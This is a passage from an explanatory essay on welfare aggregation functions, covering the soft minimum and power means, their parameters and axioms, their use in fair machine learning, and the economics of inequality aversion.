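This matters in machine learning, where engineers often rescale rewards and losses to keep training stable. If a model's losses are its squared errors in predicting income, measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes them a million times larger. An unchanged λ that gave nearly the average could then give almost pure maximin, though the engineer may think of the change as cosmetic. A λ copied from another project has no meaning without the scale of that project's losses. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, for example, λ = 1 gives no one more than 2.72 times anyone else's weight.

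Power means have the opposite weakness. Their exponent has no units, but their rankings depend on where zero is. Sheriff and Maguire propose a conversion that would let analysts start from Atkinson's unit-free ε. For a given ε, they choose the λ that makes the two families treat proportional changes in utility as similarly as possible across the observed data:

λ = ε × (sum of utilities) / (sum of squared utilities)

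The soft minimum cannot match Atkinson's family exactly. In Atkinson's family, a 1 percent rise in anyone's utility lowers that person's weight by about ε percent, whereas in the soft minimum it lowers the weight by about λu percent, which is larger for people who are better off. *Electric Vehicles Limit Equitable Access to Essential Services During Blackouts* (2024) sets ε at 1.75 and calculates the soft minimum's parameter from it.

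Sheriff and Maguire warn analysts to do this calibration once for each kind of outcome, not separately for each option. Even with a single calibration, the winner can depend on which options are included and where zero is set. Pooling the nine utilities in A, B and C gives a sum of 63 and a sum of squares of 511, so ε = 1 becomes λ = 0.123 and B wins. Removing C, which would not have won, lowers λ to 0.112, and A wins. Adding 10 to all nine utilities lowers λ to 0.057, and A wins again. The conversion therefore removes the dependence on units but brings back the dependence on the zero point and adds one on the set of options.

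Converting the parameter can also change the ranking. With ε = 0.8, the power mean ranks B first, but the soft minimum with the matching λ of 0.099 ranks A first. An analyst can avoid these problems by stating λ directly, along with the unit of utility, before calculating any scores.

### A sum or a mean inside the logarithm

The log-sum-exp functions in common software libraries add up the exponentials without dividing by n. Using one of these directly gives

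−(1/λ) ln[exp(−λu₁) + … + exp(−λu_n)] = S_λ − (ln n)/λ

If every option affects the same number of people, the extra term is a constant and doesn't change the ranking. But as λ approaches zero, the score goes to minus infinity instead of approaching the average. Option C, in which everyone has 6, scores −5 at λ = 0.1 and −104 at λ = 0.01.

If the options affect different numbers of people, the ranking can change too. At λ = 0.1, a group of three people with utilities of 6 scores −5.0 and a group of four with utilities of 7 scores −6.9, so the formula ranks the smaller, worse-off group higher. With the mean inside the logarithm instead of the sum, the scores are 6 and 7. When λ is very small, the sum makes the number of people outweigh everything else.

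The mean satisfies Dalton's principle of populations, under which replacing each person with the same number of identical people leaves welfare unchanged. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) adopts this principle as an axiom for comparing societies of different sizes. With the sum, doubling the population this way lowers the score by (ln 2)/λ, or 6.9 points at λ = 0.1. The same problem can arise when software scores groups or batches of data of different sizes.

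### Absolute and relative inequality

Economists know the soft minimum as the Kolm–Pollak function. Robert Pollak described the exponential utility function in a 1971 paper on consumer demand, and Serge-Christophe Kolm, who had also anticipated some of Atkinson's ideas, used the form to measure inequality in *Unequal Inequalities* (1976). Like Atkinson's function, it gives an equally distributed equivalent, but the matching inequality index is a difference instead of a fraction:

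index = mean − S_λ

For option A at λ = 0.1, the index is 0.99, so it would be worth giving up almost one point per person to make everyone equal. Adding 10 to everyone's utility leaves the index at 0.99. Doubling everyone's utility raises it to 3.92.

This is an absolute view of inequality, in which only differences between people count, whereas Atkinson's index is relative, so only ratios count. Kolm called absolute measures "leftist" and relative ones "rightist" (Developing Economics, *unequal inequalities revisited*, 2017), and proposed "centrist" measures between them. Most researchers use relative measures, according to *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*.

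The choice can reverse a conclusion about global inequality. The economist Finn Tarp and his co-authors found that inequality between all the world's people from 1975 to 2010 fell substantially on relative measures such as the Gini coefficient, but rose considerably on absolute ones such as the standard deviation. It also rose on their centrist measures.

The absolute view has some implausible consequences for income. Developing Economics gives an example from S. Subramanian, of the Madras Institute of Development Studies. In one society, one person has nothing and another has $1 million. In a second society, the two people have $1 million and $2 million. The absolute gap is $1 million in both, but most people would not call the two societies equally unequal.

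The relative view has similar trouble with risks. *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice* (Sheriff and Maguire, 2020) compares two people whose risks of death are 0.001 and 0.0002 with two people whose risks are 1 and 0.2. The ratio is 5 to 1 in both pairs, so a relative index rates them as equally unequal. But in the second pair, one person is certain to die and the other will probably live.

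Another reason Sheriff and Maguire prefer the soft minimum for risks and pollution is that it ranks policies the same way whether analysts describe an outcome as a risk of death or as a chance of survival. A relative measure may rank them differently. The soft minimum's rankings match because subtracting each loss from a fixed maximum M turns the loss score L_λ into a utility score of M − L_λ. The choice of M, which sets the zero point in a power mean, doesn't affect the ranking.

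Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, test both views by asking how much one person may lose for another's benefit. Two people start with the same income y. One of them then receives an unlimited gain, and the question is how far the other's income could fall before the change made things worse overall. As the lucky person's exponential term shrinks to zero, the condition for equal welfare becomes exp(−λy′) = 2 exp(−λy), where y′ is the other person's final income. This gives

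y − y′ = (ln 2)/λ

The largest acceptable loss therefore equals the doubling gap, which is a fixed sum of money whatever the starting income. If λ makes this sum $10,000, someone on $50,000 would keep at least $40,000, someone on $12,000 might keep only $2,000, and someone on $10,000 could lose everything. Fleurbaey and Zambrano regard this as a serious disadvantage because the poorest people have the least protection relative to their income.

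The acceptable loss also grows when more people gain. With two lucky people, it is (ln 3)/λ, or about $15,800 in the same example. With a million, it is almost $200,000, so at that scale the parameter protects hardly anyone on an ordinary income.

Atkinson's family instead protects a fixed share of income, but only if ε is above 1. With one other person gaining, it protects half of the starting income at ε = 2 and about 71 percent at ε = 3. At ε = 1 or below, an unlimited gain to one person could justify taking everything from the other. Fleurbaey and Zambrano think that even a fixed share may protect the poor too little. They propose a third family, with a minimum income c that is always protected and a protected share that rises as income falls. With one setting of its parameter, someone with income y keeps at least the square root of c × y. If c is $10,000, someone on $40,000 keeps at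 least half of their income, and someone on $160,000 at least a quarter.

Whether the soft minimum expresses an absolute or a relative view of income depends on how utility is defined. If utility is the logarithm of income, then exp(−λ ln y) equals y^(−λ), and the score is the logarithm of a power mean of incomes with exponent −λ. This corresponds to an Atkinson parameter ε of 1 + λ. Equal percentage changes in income add the same amount to every utility, so the soft minimum's absolute view of utility becomes a relative view of income. λ also no longer has to change with the currency unit, since switching from dollars to cents adds the same constant to every logarithm.

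Wienand and colleagues use this combination to compare generations of Americans. They sort people by their parents' income, take the average log income of each group as its utility, and apply the soft minimum across groups. Among people born in the 1950s, a 10 percent difference in parental income went with a difference of about 2.6 percent in the child's income. Among those born in the 1960s, the figure was about 3.8 percent, which means mobility had fallen. The average utility of the two generations was almost identical, so at a low λ welfare does not fall along with mobility, but under maximin the 1950s generation does substantially better. Wienand and colleagues found few rankings of generations or regions that held for every plausible λ.

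### Two readings of λ

λ can be interpreted as a degree of risk aversion. A person might have an equal chance of becoming any member of the population and have constant absolute risk aversion of degree λ, which means that she would give up the same amount to avoid a given gamble however well off she was. The soft minimum is then the lowest certain utility that she would accept in place of her chance of becoming each member. In option A with λ = 0.1, she would accept a certain 7.01 instead of an equal chance of 2, 10 or 12, although the gamble is worth 8 on average.

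Rigobon presents this as a relaxed version of Rawls's veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Sheriff and Maguire use a similar thought experiment to rank distributions of pollution. Rigobon points out that the resulting objective is still utilitarian in form, because it ranks options by the sum of a transformed utility, −exp(−λu). He suggests choosing λ according to the risk appetite of the people a model affects, and expects λ to be low for minor decisions and high for decisions about credit or criminal justice.

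Anyone who follows this advice has to measure risk appetite on the same scale as the losses, so a person's caution about gambles over money does not directly give a λ for prediction errors.

The other reading involves no imaginary chooser. Suppose that a critic may change how much each person counts in the average, in order to make an option look as bad as possible. The critic pays a penalty for moving away from equal weights. If p_i is the weight on person i and the weights add up to 1, the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

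D(p) = p₁ ln(n p₁) + … + p_n ln(n p_n)

D is zero when all the weights are equal and reaches its maximum, ln n, when one person has all the weight. The soft minimum is the lowest total that the critic can achieve:

S_λ = minimum over p of [p₁u₁ + … + p_nu_n + D(p)/λ]

The welfare weights, p*, are proportional to exp(−λu). In terms of p*, the expression in brackets equals S_λ plus 1/λ times the divergence of p from p*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so the critic's best choice is the welfare weights.

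For option A at λ = 0.1, the critic puts weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 on the three people. The weighted average falls from 8 to 6.00 and the penalty adds 1.01, so the total is 7.01, as before. When λ is small, the penalty for unequal weights is so large that the critic barely moves from equal weights, but as λ grows the penalty shrinks and nearly all the weight goes to the worst-off person. Putting all the weight on that person adds a penalty of (ln n)/λ, which explains the upper bound on the score.

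This second reading suits a designer who suspects that the data underrepresent some people and wants a model that would still work if those people were more common. Because this designer's λ reflects doubt about the data, they might lower it after collecting a better sample, whereas someone who chose the same λ out of concern for the worst-off would have no reason to. The formula is the same for both motives, so a record of the chosen value should include the reason for it.

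### Rigobon's experiments

Rigobon's 2023 paper applied the loss form to individual prediction errors, an approach that other machine learning researchers had studied as tilted empirical risk minimization. He also cited an axiomatic justification for the underlying welfare functions by the economist Kevin Roberts. For each of five public datasets, he trained models at many values of λ and recorded the average and the largest individual loss:

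| Dataset | What the model predicts | Effect of raising λ in the simplest models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS arrest records from Broward County, Florida | Reoffending within two years | Largest loss fell, average loss rose |
| Communities and Crime, United States | Level of violent crime | Largest loss fell, average loss rose |
| Marketing calls by a Portuguese bank | Whether a customer subscribes | Little improvement in the largest loss |
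| 1994 US Census | Income above $50,000 | Little improvement in the largest loss |
| Credit card holders in Taiwan | Default on payments | Almost no effect |

These results came from logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In the last three datasets, the models could do little to reduce the largest loss, so the choice of λ made little difference. For COMPAS, neural networks with more layers could greatly reduce the largest loss with little change in the average. But Rigobon measured all these losses on the same data he used for training, so a complex model may have learned the hardest cases in the sample without predicting similar people outside it any better.

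He also compared average losses between racial groups in the COMPAS data. Raising λ narrowed the gap between them, but it increased both the average loss and the largest group loss. His objective protected the worst-predicted individual, which did not help the worst-off group.

Solutions for large values of λ were also harder to compute. Rigobon cites a result showing that the guaranteed progress from each training step shrinks as λ grows. He saved time by starting each run from the solution for a slightly smaller λ. Designers with limited computing time therefore have a practical reason to stay closer to the average, whatever their ethical views.

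Rigobon warns in a footnote that, among options with the same average loss, the soft objective does not always choose the one with the lowest worst-case loss. In his example, three people have losses of (0.5, 2.75, 2.75) under one option and (1, 2, 3) under the other, so both average 2. He says the first option scores better when λ is small and worse when λ is large.

Recalculating the scores reverses that order. The losses have a variance of 1.125 in the first option and 0.667 in the second, so the second scores better at small λ. At λ = 1 the scores are 2.40 and 2.31, and lower is better. The first option has the smaller maximum loss, so it scores better at large λ, with 2.65 against 2.73 at λ = 4. The order switches at λ ≈ 2.41. Rigobon's warning is still correct, because any λ below that value selects the option with the larger worst-case loss even though the averages are equal.

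## What the axioms settle and what they leave open

Multiplying every utility by the same number never changes a power mean's ranking, and adding the same number to every utility never changes a soft minimum's ranking. Economists have proved that, under a few other conditions, called axioms, each is the only family with its property. The axioms determine which family to use, but not the value of its parameter.

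### Four basic axioms

The strong Pareto axiom requires an option to rank above another if it gives someone more utility and nobody less. Raising Person 3 from 12 to 13 in option A must therefore count as an improvement. Maximin violates this axiom because it ranks the two versions equally when the minimum stays at 2.

Anonymity requires a rule to ignore who has which utility, so (2, 10, 12) and (12, 10, 2) are equally good. A rule may still give extra weight to whoever is worst off, but not to a particular person because of who they are.

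Continuity requires that very small changes in utility never overturn a clear ranking. Leximin violates this because it ranks (6, 100, 100) above (6, 6, 6), but ranks (6, 6, 6) above (5.999, 100, 100), however many nines we add to 5.999.

Separability requires that the ranking of options not depend on the utility of people the choice doesn't affect. Suppose a fourth person has the same utility in A, B and C. The ranking must then be the same whether that utility is 1 or 100. Maximin violates this too, because it ranks C first if her utility is 100 but ties all three options if it is 1.

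The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that separability has ethical content, though economists often treat it as a mathematical convenience. Prioritarians care how badly off a person is in absolute terms, so they can accept the axiom. Egalitarians who object to some people being worse off than others also need to know how people unaffected by the choice are doing. One argument for separability is that people with no stake in a decision need not have a say in it.

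### Why the score becomes a sum

If there are at least three people, any rule that satisfies these four axioms ranks options by a sum

f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(u_n)

with the same increasing function f for everyone. The result goes back to work by the economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman in the 1950s and 1960s.

The welfare weights show why, if we assume that the score is smooth. Let R(x, y) be the weight of a person with utility x relative to a person with utility y. Separability means that R depends only on those two people's utilities, and anonymity means that it is the same function for every pair. If a third person has utility z, the three relative weights have to be consistent:

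R(x, z) = R(x, y) × R(y, z)

This can hold for every y only if R(x, y) = g(x)/g(y) for some function g. If f has slope g, the sum of f over all people has these weights. The condition requires a third person, so with only two people separability adds nothing to Pareto.

### Rescaling and shifting

Two further axioms concern the scale of utility. Invariance to a common rescaling requires the ranking to stay the same when, for example, all utilities double. Invariance to a common shift requires it to stay the same when, for example, everyone's utility rises by 10. Kevin Roberts analysed the consequences of such axioms in 1980.

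If rescaling by a factor k cannot change the ranking, it cannot change the relative weights either, so g(kx)/g(ky) = g(x)/g(y). Setting y = 1 and g(1) = 1 gives

g(kx) = g(k) × g(x)

The only continuous functions with this property are powers. Writing g(x) as x^(p−1) gives the welfare weights of the power mean.

For a shift by a, the same reasoning gives

g(x + a) = g(x) × g(a)

Let g(x) be the weight given to a small gain for someone with welfare x. If adding the same amount to everyone's welfare must leave the ranking unchanged, g must be exponential. Writing it as exp(−λx) gives the soft minimum when λ is positive. If multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number must also leave the ranking unchanged, g must be both a power function and an exponential, so it must be constant. Everyone then has the same weight, which leaves only the utilitarian sum.

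The usual argument for these axioms is that a ranking should not depend on arbitrary features of the scale:

| Arbitrary feature of the utility scale | Similar scale | Rule that remains | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Weight in kilograms or pounds | Power mean | p |
| Zero point | Years in different calendars | Exponential family | λ |
| Both | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Utilitarian sum | None |

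If well-being is like temperature, there is no aggregation parameter to set, because the axioms allow no compromise between the average and the worst-off.

Nebel (2023) argues in *Ethics without numbers* that the invariance axioms do not follow from facts about measurement. Doubling every utility could mean that an analyst has halved the unit, which changes nobody's life, or that everyone is twice as well off. A ranking must stay the same when only the unit changes, but requiring it to stay the same when everyone's welfare doubles is a further ethical claim.

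Nebel illustrates this with the exponential family. He divides each person's well-being by a fixed amount of well-being, L, before taking the exponential. Everyone having L is then better than half the people having L/2 and the other half 2L, but halving everyone's well-being in both distributions reverses the ranking. Changing the unit does not affect the ranking, because L converts along with everything else. Nebel compares L to the constant in a law of exponential decay, which does not imply that time has a natural unit. An analyst who knows only that the unit of well-being is arbitrary may therefore still use the soft minimum, as long as λ changes with the unit.

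Invariance to rescaling is also hard to combine with priority for the worse off if some people have negative utilities. The function f then needs the same exponent on both sides of zero. But priority for the worse off requires an exponent below 1 for positive utilities and above 1 for negative ones, where f is minus a power of the distance from zero. No exponent satisfies both conditions, so a continuous prioritarian rule that covers positive and negative utilities must violate either invariance to rescaling or separability.

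Roberts later criticised the approach of deriving rules from the information that utilities contain. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006), he argued that even if both levels and differences of utility are comparable between people, the approach allows only rules that ignore a range of distributional issues.

### What separates utilitarianism from leximin

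D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) used the same approach in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* to show that utilitarianism and leximin both satisfy Pareto, anonymity and separability. Both rules also rank any two options without considering utilities in a third. Their axioms differ only in which comparisons of utility between people count.

Utilitarianism compares gains and losses across people, but not levels. If we add 10 to Person 1's utility in every option, each total rises by 10, so option A still has the highest total. Leximin, which had ranked A last, now ranks it first, because Person 1 is no longer the worst off in any option.

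Leximin compares utility levels but not the size of gains. If we replace every utility by its logarithm, the order of all the numbers stays the same, so C is still the best option under leximin. The best option under the sum changes from A to B.

Comparing only utility levels leads to an extreme rule. Suppose two people prefer different options, and one of them is worse off than the other under both. If only the order of the four utilities matters, the rule must treat a tiny gain to the worse-off person and a huge loss to the other the same way as a huge gain and a tiny loss. It therefore always sides with the worse-off person, as leximin does, or always with the better-off one, as its opposite, leximax, does.

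d’Aspremont and Gevers did not think that either restriction was natural once comparisons between people were possible. They suggested allowing comparisons of both levels and gains, with a common but arbitrary unit and zero point, and asked which other rules would then satisfy the axioms. Their later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d’Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), reports the answer that Deschamps and Gevers found. Even without continuity, the only possibilities are leximin, leximax and rules that follow the utilitarian sum except perhaps in ties. More information about utilities does not by itself make room for a compromise.

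### How far the axioms restrict the parameter

The Pigou–Dalton principle limits the parameter to one side of the average. In its weak form, it requires p to be at most 1 in a power mean and λ to be at least 0 in the exponential family.

In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) extends the result to losses, such as a model's average error for each group of people, and calls a score that combines them "malfare". The basic axioms and invariance to rescaling again lead to powers, but a fairer distribution should now lower the score, so p must be at least 1. Cousins adds two axioms that make the score a power mean rather than another function that ranks distributions the same way. Doubling every loss must double the score, and if everyone has a loss of 1, the score must be 1. These two axioms keep the score in the same units as the losses.

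The two ranges of p are not mirror images. Subtracting losses from a maximum turns them into utilities, but as the maximum increases, every power mean of those utilities approaches the plain average. With p = 0 and a maximum of 5, someone who loses 4 has three times the weight of someone who loses 2. With a maximum of 100, the ratio is only 1.02. Common measures such as squared error have no natural maximum, so nothing determines which ratio is right.

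Welfare scores can also require much more data than malfare scores. Suppose everyone in one group has a utility of 1, while in another group 1 percent have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. The geometric mean of the two group averages is 0.1. But a random sample of 100 people from the second group will contain nobody with a utility of 1 about 37 percent of the time, and the estimated score will then be zero. Cousins shows that malfare scores cannot magnify sampling errors like this when p is at least 1, because the error in the score never exceeds the largest error in any group's average loss.

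Stronger principles about transfers can narrow the range of p. Under Kolm's principle of diminishing transfers, a Pigou–Dalton transfer does more good the lower in the distribution it occurs. Every p below 1 already satisfies this principle. The principle of proportional transfers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Fleurbaey and Michel, is much more demanding. It approves a leaky transfer if the giver loses the same percentage of their utility as the recipient gains.

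In option A, for example, Person 2 could give up 1 point, a tenth of 10, so that Person 1 gains 0.2, a tenth of 2. Under the principle, this is an improvement even though 80 percent of the transfer is lost. The geometric mean falls, however, because the product of the three utilities drops from 240 to 237.6. Only power means with p at −1 or lower rise after every such transfer that leaves the giver ahead of the recipient. The principle therefore sets an upper limit on p, but someone who accepts it still has to choose a value.

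Axioms about risk can pick a single value of the smoothing parameter. *A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023) uses an axiom for cases where a coin toss will determine people's utilities. If a rule would select the same option whichever way the coin falls, it should also select that option before the toss, based on expected utilities. Maximin violates this axiom. Suppose one option gives 10 to one of two people and 0 to the other, depending on the coin, and a second option gives each of them 1. Maximin selects the second option after either result, but the first before the toss, because each person's expected utility from it is 5.

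The utilitarian sum always ranks the gamble higher, and it is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with anonymity, continuity and a weak form of Pareto. Every power mean with p below 1 violates the axiom in some case of this kind. Harsanyi's better-known theorem also derives a sum from expected-utility axioms. But Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos show that the corresponding axiom selects maximin if we replace each person's expected utility with their utility in the worse outcome. The choice between the sum and maximin therefore depends on how the rule should treat risk, and people who want an intermediate value of p can reject both axioms.

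### Families that give up separability

Other one-parameter families move between the average and the minimum, and some have parameters that are easier to explain. None of the four below satisfies separability.

| Family | Meaning of the parameter | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of mean and minimum | Share t of the score that comes from the minimum | t below 0.25 | t from 0.25 to 0.5 | t above 0.5 |
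| Rank weights | Each person's weight, r, relative to the next worse-off person | r above 0.62 | r from 0.43 to 0.62 | r below 0.43 |
| Worst-off fraction | Fraction q of people in the average, starting from the worst off | q above 2/3 | Never | q below 2/3 |
| Hooker–Williams | Distance Δ above the minimum within which people get priority | Δ below 3 | Never | Δ above 3 |

The mix of mean and minimum is

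(1 − t) × mean + t × minimum

With t = 0.5, half of the score is the average and half is the worst-off person's utility, but this description can mislead people about the weights. The worst-off person has 1 + nt/(1 − t) times the weight of anyone else, so at t = 0.5 the ratio is 4 in a group of three and about a million in a group of a million. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, discuss a version that uses the total instead of the mean. The ratio is then 1/(1 − t) for any group size, and the switching values are 0.5 and 0.75. They object that how to choose t is still unclear.

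The mix satisfies both invariance axioms, but people whom the choice doesn't affect can change the result. At t = 0.6, C wins if a fourth person has 100 in every option. If she has 1 instead, the minimum is the same in every option, so A wins. Like the mean and the minimum, the mix gives the second worst-off person no priority over people who are better off.

Generalised Gini functions weight each person by rank, with the largest weight on the worst off. One simple version uses the weights 1, r, r² and so on. This is easy to explain when r = 0.5, because each person counts half as much as the next worse-off person. But the 21st person from the bottom then counts only about a millionth as much as the worst-off person. A whole country would need an r very close to 1, or weights that depend on percentiles.

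Another version multiplies the average by one minus the Gini coefficient. For three people, this gives weights in the ratio 5 to 3 to 1. B scores highest at 6.11, followed by C at 6 and A at 5.78. This version has no parameter to adjust, and Chen and Hooker question why the same fixed compromise should suit every application.

Rank weights satisfy a weaker form of separability, described by d'Aspremont and Gevers, that applies only when each person has the same rank in all the options compared. Combined with anonymity, continuity, Pareto, Pigou–Dalton, and invariance to both rescaling and shifting, this axiom leaves exactly the generalised Gini functions. These functions therefore allow a compromise between the average and the worst-off even if well-being, like temperature, is measurable only on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit. If only rescaling has to leave the ranking of options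 unchanged, power means with rank weights are also possible. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, proposes these for training models.

Full separability fails when an unaffected person's rank differs between options. With r = 0.5, B is the best option if a fourth person has 100 in every option, but C is if she has 5.5. At 5.5 she would be the worst off in C but second from the bottom in B, which moves Persons 2 and 3 to ranks with lower weights in B.

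The average of the worst-off fraction is probably the easiest rule to explain, because "the average of the worst-off 20 percent" needs no further interpretation. It gives equal weight to everyone below the cut-off and none to anyone above it, so it violates strong Pareto and gives the worst-off person no priority over others in the same fraction.

The two lowest utilities add up to 12 in all three options, so A, B and C tie when q is two thirds. A wins when q is higher, because Person 3's utility then counts, and C wins when q is lower, because the worst-off person then counts for more of the average. No value of q makes B the sole winner, although B wins over a wide range of p and λ. Choosing the family that uses q can therefore eliminate a compromise option before anyone has set the parameter.

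The Hooker–Williams function, from 2012, measures its parameter Δ in units of utility. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the score is

n × minimum + sum of max(0, u_i − minimum − Δ)

People within Δ of the worst-off person count as if they had that person's utility. Anyone further ahead counts as having that utility plus the part of their lead that exceeds Δ. At Δ = 0 the score is the utilitarian sum, and at a high enough Δ the ranking of options depends only on the minimum. Chen and Hooker favour a parameter measured in utility because planners can relate it to the problem at hand, whereas the exponent in alpha-fairness has no meaning outside the formula.

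The weights are harder to explain than Δ. In option A with Δ = 3, Persons 2 and 3 are both more than 3 points ahead of Person 1, so a small gain counts the same for all three. In option B, where the utilities are closer together, a small gain for Person 1 counts twice as much as one for Person 3, and a small gain for Person 2 doesn't count at all. The worst-off person can therefore lose priority as others move further ahead, the opposite of what happens with power means and soft minimums.

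The function also violates strong Pareto, invariance to rescaling (unless Δ changes with the unit) and even the weak Pigou–Dalton principle. It violates Pigou–Dalton in option A with Δ = 9, where moving a point from Person 3 to Person 2 lowers the score from 7 to 6 because Person 3 loses the only point that counted above the threshold.

Chen and Hooker address one of these problems, that the utilities of disadvantaged people other than the worst-off have no effect on the score. They replace maximin with a leximin-style criterion and maximise a series of functions one after another. They tested the method on allocating healthcare resources and on locating emergency shelters, where each value of Δ took at most 18 seconds to solve. Their Δ is still an amount of utility, but explaining why an option was chosen requires describing several rounds of optimisation instead of one score.

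## What the parameter stands for in welfare economics

The axioms leave the value of ε open, and it is hard to choose one without knowing what it measures. Economists use the same power function for three things. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast extra income loses value to a person as her income rises. Risk aversion measures how much she would give up to avoid a gamble. Aversion to inequality of well-being, γ, measures how much less a gain in well-being should count when it goes to someone who already has more. An economist could in principle discover η and risk aversion by studying people, whereas only γ is purely a judgement about fairness between people.

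### One curve with three meanings

Suppose a woman's well-being equals the square root of her income, which makes η 0.5. Incomes of $10,000, $40,000 and $90,000 then give her a well-being of 100, 200 and 300. If she faces an equal chance of $10,000 or $90,000, her average well-being is 200, the same as from a certain $40,000. But she may be cautious enough to accept as little as $30,000 for certain instead of the gamble. An economist who assumed that her caution came only from the falling value of each extra dollar would put η at 1, because $30,000 is the geometric mean of the two incomes. But her η is 0.5, and the rest of her caution is a dislike of risk to her well-being itself.

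Economists usually treat η and risk aversion as one number. Kaplow (2008) does so in *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income*, and considers that number an empirical matter because it affects how people behave under uncertainty. He treats only γ, the curvature of the welfare function, as a value judgement.

Measures of income inequality often mix the diminishing value of money with a principled objection to inequality. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, point out that economists who estimate a welfare function over income typically attribute its curvature to the diminishing value of money. The underlying rule is then a utilitarian sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if everyone has the same concave utility function and the planner adds up utilities, an index like Atkinson's reflects this diminishing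 value and not a principled objection to inequality.

η can also mix fact and value. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, ask what evidence supports the usual assumption that utility is concave in income, and propose treating concavity as a requirement of moral consistency. In their test, a person imagines that everyone shares her tastes, combines those tastes by the rule she favours, and checks whether she can accept the result. A utilitarian whose own utility rises in proportion to income fails the test if she also thinks transfers from rich to poor are improvements. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes a review by Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, who think most optimal tax theorists probably treat utilities as normative constructs. An η chosen on that basis already includes a judgement about fairness.

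### How η and γ combine

Suppose each person's utility is proportional to y^(1−η), where y is income and η is below 1. A planner who is averse to inequality of utility raises each utility to the power 1 − γ before adding:

(y^(1−η))^(1−γ) = y^((1−η)(1−γ))

The total aversion to inequality of income is one minus the final exponent:

ε = 1 − (1 − η)(1 − γ) = η + γ(1 − η)

If η and γ are both 0.5, ε is 0.75, not 1, because a 1 percent rise in income raises utility by only (1 − η) percent. People's utilities are therefore closer together than their incomes.

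If two people have incomes of $10,000 and $40,000 and η = 0.5, an extra dollar brings the poorer person twice as much utility as it brings the richer one. The poorer person also has half as much utility, so γ = 0.5 multiplies her relative weight by the square root of 2. Her extra dollar therefore counts 2.83 times as much, which is 4 to the power 0.75. In terms of Okun's bucket, a utilitarian would accept a leak of up to 50 percent in a small transfer from the richer person to the poorer one, while a planner with γ = 0.5 would accept up to 65 percent.

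The formula shows how double counting arises. Suppose a survey about leaky transfers of income finds an ε of 0.5, and η is also 0.5. The respondents are then utilitarians, since the falling value of income explains all their aversion. If an analyst takes this 0.5 and applies it to utilities, the total rises to 0.75, and the analyst accepts a 65 percent leak where the respondents would have stopped at 50. To avoid this, the analyst has to remove η first:

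γ = (ε − η) / (1 − η)

If η is 0.5, a survey value of 0.75 for ε gives a γ of 0.5. Okun's limit of 60 percent, which implied an ε of about 0.42, gives a γ of −0.16. Taken literally, this negative value means that he would give more weight to utility gains for people who are better off. He may instead have believed in a lower η, or had another reason to limit the transfer.

Kaplow finds a similar confusion in the literature on optimal income taxes. In 1976, the economist Nicholas Stern said he preferred an ε of 2, which means that the social value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income. That preference would be far more egalitarian than utilitarianism if people were almost indifferent to risk, but less egalitarian if their risk aversion were above 2. Whether an ethical view is more or less egalitarian than utilitarianism should not change when economists revise an estimate of how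 people behave, so Stern's preference can't be purely ethical.

James Mirrlees, who founded this literature in 1971, used the logarithm of consumption in his utility function and then applied an exponential transformation with its own parameter. Readers could take that parameter for aversion to inequality of utility. In 1982 Mirrlees explained that he was a utilitarian and had meant the transformed function to be each person's utility. The mathematics is the same on both readings, so readers could not have learned from it which one he intended.

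### Why the formula fails when η is 1 or more

Many economists put η between 1 and 2, where the formula stops working. At η = 2, the standard utility function is −1/y, which is negative at every income. If γ is also 2, the formula gives 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, which would imply that a planner with two strong aversions has no aversion overall.

This result occurs because the utilities are negative. Giving priority to the worse off then requires an exponent above 1, and so a negative γ. Kaplow shows that γ = −1 gives a total of 3 in this case, so the planner is more averse to income inequality than a utilitarian. But few people would guess that they need a negative γ to express concern for the worse off.

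At η = 1, where utility is the logarithm of income, the formula gives ε = 1 whatever γ is, but the true effect of γ depends on the units of income. Kaplow compares people with $10,000 and $100,000. An extra dollar brings the poorer person 10 times as much utility. If income is in dollars, their utilities are about 9.2 and 11.5, a ratio of 1.25, so γ = 1 raises the poorer person's total weight relative to the richer person's from 10 to 12.5. If income is in thousands of dollars, the richer person has twice the utility, and the total weight is 20. If it is in tens of thousands, the poorer person's utility is zero and her weight is infinite.

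Changing the units of income adds a constant to every logarithm, so the zero-point problem of power means arises here too. Kaplow proposes looking for a meaningful zero, such as the income below which life would not be worth living. What people give up to reduce their risk of death could help locate that income.

Suppose that η is 2 and that utility is zero at an income of $1,000. Utility is then 1/1,000 − 1/y, which is positive at higher incomes. Adding γ = 2 raises the total aversion to income inequality from 2 to 4 at an income of about $2,000, but only to 2.22 at $10,000 and 2.04 at $50,000. Kaplow concludes that, short of extreme values, γ matters much more for designing support for the very poor than for deciding how the middle class and the rich should share taxes.

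### Harsanyi's case for no extra aversion

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a planner should add up utilities. In his veil argument, an impartial observer ranks societies as if she had an equal chance of becoming each of their members. If she follows expected utility theory, she weights each member's utility by its probability, and because the probabilities are equal, the sum is the average utility. The utilities already reflect her caution about risk, so adding γ would count it twice.

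His aggregation theorem does without the imaginary chooser. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

- Each person's ranking of gambles, from better to worse for that person, follows expected utility theory.
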